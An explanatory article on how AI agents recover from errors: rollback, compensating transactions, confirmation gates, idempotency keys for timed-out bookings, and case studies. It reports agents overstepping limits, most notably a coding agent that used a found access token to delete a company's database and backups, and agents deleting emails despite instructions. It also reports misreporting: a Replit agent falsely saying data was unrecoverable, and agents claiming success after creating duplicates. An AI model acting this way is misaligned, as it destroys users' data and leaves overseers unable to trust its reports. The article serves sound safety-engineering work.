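Rollback also requires deciding what the agent should remember. If the software cancels a hotel booking and returns the agent to the search page, the note "hotel booked" becomes false, but "the free-cancellation filter is unreliable" is still true. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system that restores the agent's context along with the environment but keeps general lessons in a separate memory. A model reviews the run at intervals and, when it finds a problem, looks for the latest checkpoint that would remove the cause if restored. The system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points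 over other methods, but this result doesn't show how much the separate memory contributed.

### Compensating for what can't be restored

Restoring a checkpoint of an agent's folder doesn't cancel a hotel room the agent has booked. For actions like this, engineers use a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 and called a saga. It divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction to undo it. If an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and an airport transfer and then has to abandon the trip, it cancels the transfer first, then the hotel, then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

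Agent developers disagree about how much of the recovery to leave to the model. According to *POLAR* (2026), the system SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), ordinary software instead reads a log of completed actions and runs their compensations in reverse order. The second approach does not rely on the memory of a model that has just made an error, but someone still has to supply a correct compensation for each action.

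A compensating action, such as a refund, rarely restores the original state exactly. The customer was still charged, and may have run short of money before the refund arrived. A compensating action can also fail halfway. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems, and finds that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

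### Stopping before an irreversible action

If nobody can undo an action, any safeguard has to come before the action. The software can preview the effect, ask for confirmation or refuse. Chen and colleagues' agents simulate a command before running it where they can. *POLAR* describes a system that looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a tool call and blocks the call if its reversibility score is too low. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would allow irreversible actions only with explicit authorisation.

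The most familiar of these safeguards is asking the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the consultant CJ Combs describes a scheduling agent that could invite the wrong person to a meeting, so he had it show the user the proposed meeting and ask for confirmation. This works only if the user reads the proposal, and people often trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

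### How an agent books twice

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether its action happened. Suppose it sends a hotel booking and the request times out. The hotel may never have received the request, or may have made the booking and failed to deliver the reply. Sending the request again could book a second room, while giving up could leave the traveller without one.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. The table shows how often six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced a duplicate.

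| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

The models avoided duplicates in the first case by checking, before they tried again, whether the action had already happened. The same check misled them in the third case, because the first request went through only after they had found nothing and sent it again.

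After a request times out and a search finds no result, an agent can't tell whether the request was lost or is just slow, however carefully it checks. If the agent eventually tries again, it will create a duplicate whenever the first request takes longer than the agent waited, but if it never tries again, the task will stay undone whenever the request was lost. Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99 per cent of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84 per cent right.

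An idempotency key is a better remedy. It is a label attached to a request, and the service carries out at most one request with each label. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the original result. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the second.

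Automatic retries make the problem worse by repeating actions that have already been completed. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used software that resent every failed call up to three times. When the reply to a completed action was lost, the software duplicated the action in 66 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51 per cent with GLM-5.2. There were no duplicates when the calls used keys that every service recognised.

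### A recovery procedure

Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lisbon sent a hotel request that timed out, checked and found no booking, and sent the request again. The hotel has now accepted both requests, as bookings H1 and H2. The agent has a record only of H2. It has used that booking number to arrange an airport transfer and has emailed it to the user.

The evidence supports the following procedure, although the sequence as a whole is an inference from separate experiments.

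| Step | For the double booking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Block further bookings, payments and messages | Mostly inferred |
| Read the true state from outside the agent | Get all bookings from the hotel and all charges from the card company | Tested |
| Find what depended on the error | Search for both booking numbers in emails and other bookings | Inferred |
| Choose a repair | Cancel H1 and keep H2 | Rollback tested, cancellation inferred |
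| Restart with a clean context and an exact state record | Open a new session with the user's request and the confirmed bookings | Tested in parts, on other tasks |
| Verify | Query the hotel and card company again | Tested as a way to detect errors |
| Record the cause | Save the trace and the time of each request | Inferred |

After an error, the software should stop the agent by removing its permission to make changes, because an instruction to wait may not be enough. In the inbox experiment, some agents deleted emails even after the user had repeated the instruction not to. Further actions may also make an error worse. Among Li's runs with a slow request, agents that never sent it again produced duplicates in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for those that sent it again within a minute. The agents chose whether to resend, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

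**Checking the true state** before resending a request raised recovery after a lost reply from 43 to 75 per cent on four tasks, in a test that Sah and colleagues added after their main study. The source must also be up to date. When Li's agents checked first after a lost reply, 13.4 per cent of runs still produced a duplicate if the service's list lagged behind, compared with 0.8 per cent if it didn't. In the hotel case, the hotel's own list should be read again after a delay, in case a third request is still on its way.

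**Finding what depended on the error.** Hu and colleagues' desktop agents often identified an error but corrected only some of its consequences. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier, which every tool would record along with what the task read and changed. A search for that identifier would find the hotel bookings, the transfer and the email together.

**Choosing a repair.** The transfer and the email both use H2, so cancelling H1 does the least damage. If the agent cancelled both H1 and H2 and started again, it would have to correct the transfer and might find that the price had risen. Repairs are harder when an action stops halfway. When Sah and colleagues tested such cases, resending never worked, and checking first worked on only one of four tasks. On the other three, the agent either couldn't see the unfinished change or had no permitted way to repair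 it.

When the agent is restarted, the new session should contain the user's original message and a short record taken from the hotel, showing that H2 is active from 14 to 17 May and that H1 is cancelled with its refund due. It should leave out the failed attempts. Evidence from tasks other than booking supports this approach. Agents do better when their history contains fewer errors, and Serval's small model recovered its place when software supplied the correct count.

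Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90 per cent of the runs where they had produced a duplicate. A program should therefore confirm that exactly one booking is active and that the refund has arrived. Checking the budget might not reveal the error. If the flight cost £210 and each booking £190, the total with two bookings would be £590, within the user's limit of £600.

The record of an error should include its cause. In this run, the cause was a slow request to a service that didn't use keys, and only the times in the trace and the hotel's records can show that. An agent asked to learn from the run might write "Always check before booking again", even though it did check. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often blamed the wrong cause when they drew lessons from failures.

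### Two deleted databases

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its main database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That single call removed both the live data and the backups stored with it, which the founder, Jer Crane, said took nine seconds.

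Accounts differ on how much Railway restored. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that only a three-month-old backup was usable and that Crane was helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine also writes that PocketOS couldn't fully recover data from the most recent months. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* attributes the news of the restoration to both Crane and Railway.

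The reports probably describe different moments. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. The best-supported conclusion is that PocketOS got its data back after a serious disruption, though this rests on statements by the two companies involved.

Several safeguards were missing. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but does not explicitly say that the restored data came from them. Other customers can't count on the same help. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked Railway to restore lost data, and Railway replied that it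 does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model generated this answer after the deletion, so it is not evidence of what caused the deletion, though press reports called it a confession. The trace could show whether the agent had opened the documentation, but it couldn't confirm that the agent had "guessed".

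An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted, without permission, a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and then told him that nobody could restore the data. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated this, and that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Replit later made the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. After such a loss, the user should ask the provider what it can restore and leave the remaining data alone until it replies.

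### Designing for error

Designers have long assumed that people will make errors, and have tried to make those errors harmless. Undo is the best-known example. Another is what the designer Donald Norman calls a forcing function, which prevents one step until another has happened. Many cash machines, for instance, return the card before they release the money, because people who have their money tend to walk away without the card.

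Both ideas work for agents, but the safeguard has to be in the part of the system the agent uses. Railway had built its undo window into the dashboard, where people click, and has since added it to the programming interface. A confirmation box needs more change, because people dismiss a familiar box out of habit and an agent may be able to send the confirmation itself. The approval has to come from a person or program that the agent doesn't control.

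Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. Li's results suggest that whether an agent keeps going depends on the situation. When a fault left it unclear whether an action had gone through and the service offered no way to check, leading models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of runs. When they could check, they usually did and trusted the answer, even if it was out of date.

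An agent's speed matters most for safeguards that rely on somebody noticing an error as it happens. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion. A 48-hour delay still works however fast the agent acts, because it only has to give people time to notice the loss. Even 48 hours can be too short, though. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway customer asked for help after the window had closed, and the company couldn't recover the project.

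An agent's speed also lets an error spread, because the agent can take dozens more steps before anyone looks. Holding back the agent's changes until someone can check them limits the spread. For a cleaning company, Combs set up a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store, where an employee can reject them before they overwrite good ones.

Undoing an error is harder when several agents work at once, because restoring an old copy to remove one agent's error could erase another's correct work. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting only one agent make changes at a time, but this loses some of the speed that makes agents useful.
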